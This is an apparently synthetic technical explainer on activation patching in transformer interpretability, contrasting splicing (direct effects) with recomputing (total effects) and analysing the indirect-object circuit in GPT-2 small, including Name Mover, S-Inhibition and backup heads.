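# Splicing and recomputing in activation patching: what each measures and where they disagree

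## The two interventions and what each one measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one of its internal values (an activation) with the value from a run on a different input, and records how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis. Researchers mostly use it on transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

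After overwriting a value in a network, a researcher can treat the later results that depend on it, directly or indirectly, in two ways. In *splicing*, the researcher keeps those results as they were before the patch, so only the patched value itself reaches the output in its new form. This measures the patched component's direct effect. In *recomputing*, the researcher runs all later layers again on the altered input, which measures the component's total effect. "Activation patching" means recomputing unless otherwise specified. The two effects can differ greatly, can have opposite signs, and can rank a model's components in a different order, so anyone reading a patching result needs to know which one was measured.

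### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model carries one vector for each token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the now common view of this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, every component adds its output to it, and later components take their input from the sum.

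Attention heads and MLPs add vectors to the stream, and each layer consists of a row of heads followed by one MLP. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (its attention pattern), uses them to sum linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP, also called a feed-forward block, multiplies the vector at a single position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Information can therefore move from one position to another only through an attention head.

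After the last layer the model takes the stream at the last position, which is the sum

x_final = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs,

normalises it, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix that has one column for each token of the vocabulary. A common normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales it with learned gains; LayerNorm, which GPT-2 has, subtracts the mean first. Leave the denominator aside and the step from x_final to the logits is linear, so each component makes its own separate addition to each logit. Splicing depends on this.

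A single logit means little, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Experimenters therefore usually report the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probabilities because it is close to linear in the residual stream and because a component that raises both logits equally does not affect it. They also warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can increase the logit difference, and so look like an improvement, because it lowers the wrong token's logit too.

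### Base run, source run and the direction of a patch

The procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and saves, say, the outputs of its MLPs. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the base run), replaces one MLP's output with the one saved from the source run, and compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating this for every MLP shows where the identity of the landmark matters. Because both prompts are English statements about a place, the results leave out components that deal with English or with places in general. The same procedure with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the source would instead locate the representation of the language.

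Often one prompt produces the behaviour under study (the clean prompt) and the other does not (the corrupted prompt). Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run and shows what the behaviour needs. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run and shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a small example of denoising. Its corrupted prompts contain in-context examples labelled by another task's rule. On one task, patching in clean keys and values (the vectors that an attention layer takes from each position) at the second attention layer restored accuracy to the clean level.

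Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if both A and B are intact. Noising finds both A and B, because corrupting either one breaks C. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one in a corrupted run leaves the other corrupted, and C still fails. If either A or B is enough for C, noising finds neither and denoising finds both. This difference doesn't depend on the choice between splicing and recomputing. Either direction can be used with either mode, so a full description of a patch includes both the direction and the mode.

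### Splicing and recomputing, step by step

Both procedures begin the same way. The researcher runs the source prompt and stores the output of the component of interest, then runs the base prompt and stores everything. The researcher then takes the difference Δ between the component's source output and its base output.

Recomputing then goes like this:

1. Start the base run again and let it proceed normally up to the chosen component.
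2. Put the source value in place of the component's own output, so that the residual stream from there on differs by Δ.
3. Let every later head and MLP compute its output from the altered stream. Many of these outputs will differ from their stored values, and each difference alters the input of the components after it.
4. Normalise, unembed, and compare the logits with those of the base run.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* states that, in the third step, every activation outside the patch is "recomputed from the corrupted input". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) likewise defines a patched run as replacing a value when the computation reaches it and then continuing the computation.

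Splicing with everything downstream frozen is shorter. The researcher takes the stored x_final of the base run and computes

logits = Unembed(Norm(x_final + Δ)).

No layer runs again. The formula works because x_final is a sum that includes the component's old output, so adding Δ replaces that term with the new output and leaves every other term at its stored value. Poonia and Jain (2025) do this in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* when they subtract a component's output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation and add the output from the other run. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the same operation for any receiver. To change only what A sends to a later component B, they replace B's input x with x − A(base prompt) + A(source prompt). This is splicing into the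 output when the receiver is the final normalisation and unembedding. Other receivers lead to path patching, which became a procedure in the work on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

The sum in x_final includes only components at the last token position. A head or MLP at an earlier position adds to a different sum, and its influence has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the output, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out. If all heads are frozen, that influence is exactly zero. A fully frozen splice therefore measures zero effect for every component at the Colosseum's position, however much the answer depends on that component, so these zeros are not evidence that the early positions don't contribute.

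Splicing also takes less computation than recomputing. Chinchilla 70B, the model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components at each position. One stored run per prompt is enough to splice all of them, while recomputing takes a separate patched run for each. Researchers therefore often use splicing results to choose which components to test by recomputing.

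### Direct, total and indirect effects

The names of the effects come from causal inference, where a mediator is a variable that lies on a path between a cause and its outcome. Let Y(a, m) be the output when the patched component has the value a and the later components have the values m. In the base run these are a₀ and m₀. The patch sets a₁, and m₁ stands for the values that the later components take in response. Then

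- direct effect = Y(a₁, m₀) − Y(a₀, m₀),
- total effect = Y(a₁, m₁) − Y(a₀, m₀),
- indirect effect = Y(a₀, m₁) − Y(a₀, m₀).

Splicing measures the direct effect, and recomputing measures the total effect. Measuring the indirect effect takes a separate experiment, in which the component keeps its base value while the later components take the values they would have had after the patch, m₁. McGrath and colleagues define all three effects similarly, except that for the indirect effect they take the later components' values from the source run. Those values equal m₁ only if the change of prompt reaches the later components only through the patched component.

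For example, suppose a model's first component has the value a, its second computes b = max(0, 4 − a), and its output is y = a + b. In the base run, a = 3, so b = 1 and y = 4. Patching a to 0 with b frozen at 1 gives an output of 1, so the direct effect is −3. If b is recomputed instead, it rises to 4 and the output is still 4, so the total effect is 0. The remaining combination, with a at 3 and b at 4, gives an output of 7, so the indirect effect is +3.

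Recomputing shows that the output stays the same without a, while splicing shows that a supplied three of the four units of output in the original run. Both results are correct, because the rest of the model compensates when a is removed. Real models also compensate in this way, which is called self-repair.

In this example the direct effect and the indirect effect add up to the total, and it is tempting to treat that as a rule. It holds because y is a plain sum. Let the output be (a + b)² and leave everything else as it was:

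| Values | a | b | a + b | Change | (a + b)² | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 3 | 1 | 4 | | 16 | |
| Splicing: new a, stored b | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −15 |
| Stored a, new b | 3 | 4 | 7 | +3 | 49 | +33 |
| Recomputing: new a, new b | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The direct effect is now −15 and the effect through b alone is +33. These add up to +18, but the total effect is 0. The remaining −18 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither change produces by itself. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives 15, which is what the response of b contributes once a has already changed (the step from 1 to 16). The same response contributes 33 while a is unchanged. Both are defensible values for the part of the effect that goes through b, but the subtraction gives only the first and doesn't show that there is a second.

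*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) splits a total effect into a pure direct part, a pure indirect part and an interaction. It derives the interaction's size as the product of the changes in the two summed terms and the curvature of the function that turns their sum into the output. For the square, the curvature (the second derivative) is 2 everywhere, a changes by −3 and b by +3, so the interaction is 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18, as above. If the function is a straight line between the points being compared, the curvature and the interaction are both zero.

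Poonia and Jain compute indirect effects by subtraction, which probably introduces little error in their case. They measure a logit relative to the mean logit of the answer options and count every later component as a mediator, so the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step between the sum of component outputs and that measure. If the normalisation's denominator were fixed, the subtraction would be exact. Subtraction becomes risky when the output measure is a probability, or when the researcher freezes only some of the later components, because the unfrozen ones then depend nonlinearly on the patched and frozen values together.

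Interaction also makes noising and denoising give different results. In the squared example, the reverse patch starts from a base run with a = 0 and b = 4 and sets a to 3. The spliced output goes from 16 to 49, a direct effect of +33, compared with −15 for the forward patch. The sizes of these effects differ by exactly the interaction, 18. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for recomputed patches in real models and measure how much it affects the ranking of attention heads. On a subject–verb agreement task whose prompt pairs differ in one word, the noising and denoising rankings agree almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task about completing a year, where the two prompts differ more, the correlation falls to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. When prompts are close, both changes are small, so the interaction, which depends on their product, is even smaller.

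### Freezing is a matter of degree

The interventions so far froze either all later components or none, but a researcher can also freeze only some of them. A full freeze holds every later head and MLP at its stored value. Freezing only the attention heads lets the MLPs at the patched position still respond. Freezing only the attention patterns keeps each later head's weights over the positions but applies them to recomputed vectors. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this last option in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They replace the attention weights of every head from the patched block onward with those of the unpatched run, and they call the part of an effect that then disappears the part that runs through attention. Both partial freezes need a new pass through the layers, while the full freeze does not.

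The meaning of "direct effect" depends on what is frozen. If the heads are frozen and the MLPs are recomputed, the direct effect includes everything the MLPs do with the patched value. If only the attention patterns are frozen, it also includes much of what the heads do. Two papers can therefore correctly report different direct effects for the same head on the same prompts.

A partial freeze can have an effect outside the range between a full freeze and no freeze. The small example shows this with a different patch, which changes a from 3 to 5, with the output still a + b. Splicing keeps b at 1 and gives an output of 6, an effect of +2. Recomputing gives b = max(0, 4 − 5) = 0 and an output of 5, an effect of +1. If we freeze only the on/off state of the maximum, which was "on" in the base run, and let the rest of b respond, then b = 4 − 5 = −1, a value the real component could never produce.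 The output is then 4, and the effect is 0. This is rather like freezing an attention pattern while the vectors under it change.

The denominator of the final normalisation is the last thing a researcher can freeze, and papers often mention the choice only in a footnote. The formula Unembed(Norm(x_final + Δ)) recomputes it after the patch. McGrath and colleagues instead hold it at its base value σ, so the direct effect is Δ divided by σ, times the gains and the unembedding matrix, and the direct effects of different components add up exactly. The two versions usually nearly agree. Lieberum and colleagues observe that patching one component changes the final root mean square only slightly, but that this may fail when a researcher zeroes components in the last few layers, which contribute most of it. For example, if a stream has only two entries, 7 and 1, its root mean square is 5, and the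 first entry after normalisation, which we treat as the output, is 1.4. A patch that subtracts 6 from the first entry leaves 1 and 1, with a root mean square of 1. The output then falls by 1.2, to 0.2, with the stored denominator, but only by 0.4, to 1.0, with the recomputed one.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes the least compute of these methods and needs no source run. It multiplies a component's output in an ordinary run by the unembedding column of the right token or, for a logit difference, by that column minus the wrong token's column. Ferrando and colleagues give both forms. Lieberum and colleagues also divide by the root mean square of the final residual stream, so that the result is in units of actual logits.

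McGrath and colleagues show that, with the denominator fixed, attribution equals, up to its sign, the direct effect of replacing the component's output with zero. When the replacement comes from a source run, the direct effect also includes the amount that the replacement itself adds to the logit. They expect this extra term to be negligible if the source prompts are well chosen. In the small example, the attribution of a is 3. Splicing in 0 changes the output by −3, but splicing in 2 changes it by only −1. When the two prompts in a pair differ very little, the extra term can therefore cancel most of the attribution.

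Lieberum and colleagues compared direct effects, which take less compute to measure, with total effects in Chinchilla 70B. They ranked the model's components by direct effect on multiple-choice questions and found that 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 per cent of all the positive direct effect. They then patched each of the 45 with recomputing to measure its total effect. The total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had clearly smaller total effects. The researchers guess that this reflects calibration by later layers or an artefact of the fixed denominator, but they have no settled explanation. One head in layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with a spike in total effect because it supplies a crucial input to later heads.

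Attribution is more useful as a first filter with an explicit error bound. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, rank the 384 heads of Pythia-410M by attribution and keep the top 192. They patch or ablate these one by one with all later computation active, and search the best 48 for small sets that act together. They prove that cumulative attribution predicts the effects of the interventions to within a margin that bounds the contributions of the final normalisation and the responses of later components. The paper is clear that the additive structure of the residual stream does not guarantee a small margin, so that assumption has to be checked. Both studies can miss a head that works only through other heads, because its attribution is near zero and it may never reach the second stage. The layer-24 head in Chinchilla passed the filter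 because it also had some direct effect.

### Where the two modes must agree

Splicing and recomputing give the same answer when no later component responds to the patch, because freezing those components then changes nothing. One example is a patch to the last layer's MLP at the last position, after which only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. A later component can also be present but unaffected by the change. In the small example, b is 0 both before and after a goes from 5 to 6, so both modes give an effect of +1. The modes can also agree when later components do respond, if two of them respond by equal and opposite amounts.

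At the opposite extreme, the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at some layer, at every position, and recomputes. The result is known in advance, because Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the patched run gives exactly the output of the source run. This requires that both prompts have the same length, with positions and padding aligned, and that each block takes its input from the preceding block alone. Everything after the patched layer then depends on the prompt only through the states at that layer, and since those states now come from the source run, everything after them matches the source run too. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a set of states a complete cut. The last block's output at the last position is a complete cut by itself, since the logits depend on nothing else.

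A recomputed patch on a complete cut gives the same 100 per cent at every layer, so it can't show where in the model anything happens. It is still useful for testing the code, because if the output differs from the source run's, the patch is in the wrong place or something downstream has stayed frozen by accident.

The guarantee does not hold for a patch at a single position, which is only a partial cut. One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples is a film review whose two versions differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about half as far as patching the full layer. A partial patch mixes two prompts in one run, and it can also overshoot, giving a result outside the range between the two prompts' own results. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb positions at layers 14 and 15 produced about 120 per cent of the effect of exchanging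 the entire input.

This identity does not generally hold for splicing. In the small example, a source run with a = 0 has b = 4 and an output of 4. Because a is the whole state of its layer, recomputing after the patch also gives 4. Splicing gives 1, which neither run produced, because it combines the source run's a with the base run's b. When the patch is at the last block's output, nothing remains to freeze, so splicing gives the same output as the source run.

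### Stored values that change nothing

A stored value in a patched run is a freeze only if the patch could otherwise have changed it. Language models of this kind use causal masking, so the computation at a token position draws only on that position and the ones before it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* includes this rule in its definition of a layer, where the attention output at position i is a function only of positions 1 to i. A patch at position i therefore cannot alter anything at an earlier position, at any depth, or in any layer before its own.

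An efficient program can therefore copy all of those values from the base run. This caching changes the running time but not the result, which matches a full recomputation apart from rounding. For example, in a 24-layer model with a ten-token prompt, a patch to the residual stream at the eighth position after layer 20 can change only the outputs of the last four layers at the last three positions. That is 12 of the 240 layer outputs, and the program can copy the other 228.

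Freezing also reuses stored values, but it alters the result because those values would have changed after the patch. Caching and freezing are easy to confuse in code, because a program that reuses stored keys and values for the patched position or any later position accidentally freezes part of the computation. Running a few patches with the cache switched off and comparing the logits with those from the cached runs shows whether this has happened.

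### Mediation and amplification

Recomputing carries a patch's effects through the whole model, so it works well for measuring how much a component matters but poorly for identifying the route by which it affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this limit with two ways of wiring three components. Under mediation, A influences the output C only through B. Under amplification, A influences C directly, and B, which also takes input from A, boosts or cancels A's signal. Default patching of the components gives the same pattern of results for both.

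The small example has the second wiring, with b doing the cancelling. Since a + max(0, 4 − a) always equals max(a, 4), we can build a network with the first wiring that computes the same function, by setting b = max(a, 4) and outputting b alone. If we patch a to any value and recompute b, the two networks give the same output, so no number of these experiments can distinguish them. A single splice can, because setting a to 0 with b frozen changes the output by −3 in the example and leaves it unchanged in the new network, where a affects the output only through b.

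Patching B as well can give a hint about whether A has another route to the output. Under pure mediation, all of A's effect passes through B, so inserting B's response by itself must reproduce the whole effect of patching A. If it reproduces less, A has some other route. But in a model with hundreds of later components, that route may run through any of them, and the researcher has to hold the other components fixed to establish that it is the direct one.

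### What papers call these things

Splicing has no standard name. Papers that use it describe it in terms of direct effects, frozen activations or path patching to the logits, and some give only a formula. Recomputing usually has no name because it is the default.

The name of the effect also depends on what is treated as the cause. McGrath et al. and Ferrando et al. treat the patched component as the cause, so a recomputed patch measures its *total* effect. Vaidyanathan et al. and Tanyel and Ayvaz treat the whole input as the cause and the component as a mediator, so the same patch measures the input's *indirect* effect through the component. Both usages are correct, but a reader who applies the first group's meaning of "indirect" to the second group's papers would wrongly conclude that the measurement leaves out the component's own contribution to the logits.

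Phrases about holding things fixed can also be misread. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, construct an ablated model by changing one component while "holding fixed all other parts". The other parts stay fixed as functions, but the values they return can change, so the procedure is ordinary recomputing. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, also use "splice" differently. They "splice in" the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activation and then let the later layers run on it, so this is a recomputed patch.

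## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

For one small task, researchers have measured the same attention heads both with later heads frozen and with everything recomputed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the mean logit difference (right name minus wrong name) is 3.56, and the right name has the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

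The researchers take replacement values from runs on the same templates filled with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no name is the clear answer. The base run uses the Mary-and-John sentence and the source run uses the three-name sentence, so these patches are noising.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

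| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | L2H2, L4H11 | record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | attend from the last position to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
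| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | contribute more when the Name Movers are missing |

### Path patching, pass by pass

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a new procedure, path patching. It measures how much a sender (one head) affects a receiver (the end of the residual stream, or an input of another head) without the help of other heads. With L9H9 as sender and the end of the residual stream as receiver, it takes four forward passes:

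1. Run the source prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the base prompt and store every activation.
3. Run the base prompt again with L9H9 at its source value and every other head at its stored base value. Compute the MLPs and normalisations afresh, and save the value that the receiver would have.
4. Run the base prompt once more, put the saved value in at the receiver, and compute everything after it normally. With this receiver, only the final normalisation and the unembedding are left.

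The freeze in the third pass keeps the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11 from responding to the change. The MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11 are still recomputed from the altered stream. The "direct effect" in this study therefore includes the head's own addition to the logits and the effect of the later MLPs' responses to it, but excludes every route through another head. A full splice, Unembed(Norm(x_final + Δ)), would also hold those three MLPs fixed and could give a different number for the same head on the same prompts. There is less room for a difference in layer 11, where a head has only one MLP after it.

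The paper leaves unclear how much the MLPs add to a Name Mover's direct effect. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer's does little harm, but knocking out all of them at once takes the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs therefore matter jointly, which is a reason not to assume that their share of the direct effect is negligible, though it doesn't show that they carry the Name Movers' signal.

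When the receiver lies inside the model, the fourth pass also recomputes the layers after it. An attention head sets its attention pattern by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. To measure how L8H6 affects the Name Movers' queries, the researchers patch L8H6 in the third pass and save the resulting queries. In the fourth pass, they restore L8H6's original output and replace only the Name Movers' queries with the saved ones. This changes where the Name Movers attend and what they output, which in turn changes the inputs to all later heads.

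This version splices from sender to receiver and recomputes from receiver to output. Its results for Name Mover queries and for logits are therefore not directly comparable. Later heads can offset a change in a Name Mover's query, but not a change sent directly to the logits, because the procedure freezes those heads in that case.

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) credits the technique to this study and extends it to any set of paths through a network. The method gives each path its own copy of the components it runs through, so one path can carry the source prompt while the rest carry the base prompt. A researcher can then state exactly which paths count as direct, including those through MLPs.

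The researchers' own test case shows that a hypothesis limited to the shortest paths can miss much of a head's effect. They studied two induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. A hypothesis with only the simplest paths into these heads explained 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths, mostly through other first-layer heads, raised this to 73.5 per cent.

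### S-Inhibition heads act through other heads

Five heads stand out when the receiver is the end of the residual stream. Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 sharply lowers the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 raises it. The S-Inhibition heads, including L8H6, do not stand out, so a researcher with only this measurement would have no reason to examine them further.

When the Name Movers' queries are the receiver, however, patching any of the four S-Inhibition heads causes a clear drop. Patching all four at once moves the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

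Wang and colleagues also patched the outputs of all four heads together and recomputed everything downstream. They suspected that the heads pass on two signals, which name is repeated and where it first occurs, so they took replacement values from sentences that alter one signal or both. The logit difference fell from a baseline of 3.55 to 2.45 when a random name replaced the repeated one, and to −0.99 when only the position signal was reversed. With both signals reversed it was −3.16, close to the baseline with its sign flipped. Patching these four heads can therefore reverse the model's answer even though their direct effect is small.

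Recomputing was a deliberate choice here because the later Name Movers, Backup Name Movers and Negative Name Movers depend on earlier heads of the same classes, and the paper's path patching leaves out that dependence.

Measurements of single heads give the same result. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced one head at a time with its value from a three-name sentence and recomputed the rest. Replacing L8H6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21, the largest drop among all 144 heads. The other three S-Inhibition heads ranked third, fourth and sixth. L5H5, an Induction head that works at the second "John", ranked second. Its direct effect on the answer is zero by construction because that position is not the last, but its total effect is 1.08.

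### Name Movers have large direct effects, but removing them costs little

The disagreement goes the other way for the Name Movers. They have the largest positive direct effects in the model, and there is good evidence that they copy the names they attend to. If one of them attends fully to a name, its output puts that name among the five highest logits in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

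Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three heads at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over three-name sentences (mean ablation) and recomputed everything after it. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.18.

To find out why, they repeated the path patching inside the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Movers. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The researchers guess, but do not test, that the cause is dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training, which would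 reward a model for having spares.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a cruder knockout that sets outputs to zero. On their prompts, removing the three Name Movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

They also combined the two modes in one experiment. After removing the Name Movers, they held a set of backup heads, which they chose with their own ranking method, at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell sharply. Only these heads' ability to respond had changed, so the extra fall measures how much their response had compensated for the removal. This partial freeze is more informative here than a full one because it attributes the compensation to particular heads.

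Part of the recovery comes from the two Negative Name Movers. Wang and colleagues found that both were less harmful after the knockout, and L10H7 even had a positive direct effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers a mechanism: these heads lower the logit of a token the model is already about to predict, so when the Name Movers write less "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress.

L11H10 also compensates for the loss of L10H7. When L10H7 suppresses a token, the model no longer predicts it, so L11H10 has little left to suppress. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction in place, and L11H10 suppresses it instead. *Copy Suppression* estimates that this route through L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect.

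The two modes even disagree about the sign of one Name Mover's effect. With the other heads frozen, replacing L9H6 by its value from a three-name sentence lowers the logit difference by one of the largest amounts that Wang and colleagues report. With everything recomputed, Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that the same kind of replacement raises it by 0.47. The two studies use different samples, and perhaps different token positions, so the comparison is inexact. But a difference in samples is unlikely to make one of the strongest positive heads appear to be the third most harmful of 144. The more natural explanation is that later heads more than make up for the loss of L9H6, whereas b in the small example rose only by as much as a had fallen.

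### Noising against denoising, with everything recomputed

Noising and denoising also disagree on this circuit, and their disagreement is easy to mistake for the one between splicing and recomputing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a normal sentence and a three-name sentence from the same template, and patched each of the 144 heads in both directions. The noising score is how far the logit difference falls when a three-name value is patched into the normal run, and the denoising score is how far it rises when a normal value is patched into the three-name run.

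Both measures recompute every later layer, so neither is a direct effect in the sense of splicing. They differ in which run the head is patched into. The paper uses "pure direct effect" for the effect of changing the prompt while the head's output stays fixed, which is the effect through all paths that bypass the head.

The scores hardly describe the same circuit. In this table, the interaction is the noising score minus the denoising score, and the ranks are among all 144 heads, with the most helpful first.

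| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction | Rank, denoising | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name Mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| L7H9 | S-Inhibition | +0.197 | +0.991 | +0.794 | 8 | 3 |
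| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Denoising ranks the three Name Movers at the top and L8H6 near the bottom, while noising ranks L8H6 first and drops L9H6 to 142nd. This closely resembles the contrast between direct and total effects, probably because of something simple in these prompts.

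The three-name sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Patching L9H9's output from the normal run into the run on that sentence adds "Mary" to the residual stream, but the Negative Name Movers have no earlier "Mary" to attend to and suppress. Little offsets the addition, so the score should be close to the direct effect even though every later head is recomputed.

L8H6 scores close to zero for a related reason. Its output affects where the Name Movers attend, but the three-name sentence contains none of the names used in the logit difference. Denoising gives results similar to those of splicing because these names are missing, so a different source prompt could make the two methods' results differ.

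When comparing papers, it matters whether the results differ in mode, direction or both. Wang and colleagues' path patching of Name Movers uses noising with later heads frozen. It differs from the noising scores of Vaidyanathan and colleagues mainly in mode, and those scores differ from the denoising scores only in direction. Comparing the path-patching results with the denoising scores changes both, so agreement or disagreement doesn't show which choice was responsible. Neither paper reports the remaining combination, denoising with later heads frozen.

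The rank correlation between noising and denoising across all heads is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It depends strongly on the choice of corrupted prompt, and rises to 0.919 in GPT-2 small when the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names.

The prompts that make the two rankings agree also hide part of the circuit. Swapping the names presumably leaves the position of the repeated name unchanged, so heads that carry the position signal have no change to transmit, and none of the four Induction heads is in the top 26 of the noising ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore do not treat a small interaction as a goal in itself.

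The researchers also moved six heads step by step from their normal values to their source values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the researchers' formula predicts.

The interaction mostly disappears in models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into transformer weights so that researchers know the circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was zero for every component and every input pair. A ranking method may therefore pass a test on compiled models and still depend heavily on the direction of the patch in a trained model.

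Denoising scores also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation across prompts is larger than the average score. The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but a head's score on a single sentence can be far from its average.

### Which backups respond to the loss

If the backups replace the Name Movers when those are removed, each backup should matter more in their absence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by patching each backup twice, once with the three Name Movers intact and once with them patched too, and recomputing both times.

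Three of the four backups that behave like Name Movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, fail the test because their effects change by no more than 0.02. The fourth, L10H6, gains 0.10. Larger gains come from heads that resemble the Name Movers less. L10H2, which copies both names equally, goes from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2 normally favours "John" and harms the answer, with an effect of −0.36, but its effect is +0.24 without the Name Movers.

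This complicates the simple backup story but doesn't quite refute the earlier finding. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much it had grown. They also used average values for the knockout, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from one matched sentence. A head's direct effect can also grow without changing its total effect if later heads cancel the growth. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring direct and total effects on the same prompts, before and after the same knockout.

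Gong and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the Name Movers are removed. A random backup head ranks above a random other head with probability 0.941. If three of the eight backups ranked no better than chance, this probability could be at most about 0.81, so some of the three must rank well.

The measure differs, though, in using zero ablation and the size of the change in the whole output distribution, not the signed difference between two names. A head can also rank high even if it grows only a little, as long as most other heads grow less. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, matched to the Name Movers in depth and in the damage they cause, the probability fell to about 0.40, which is below chance, so something in the backups does respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

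L10H7, which is not classed as a backup, has the largest single response to the loss of the Name Movers. Its effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52, while the changes of the eight backups add up to about 1.06. Recomputed effects overlap, so these numbers are not shares of a fixed total, but they suggest that the end of L10H7's suppression contributes at least as much as the backups do.

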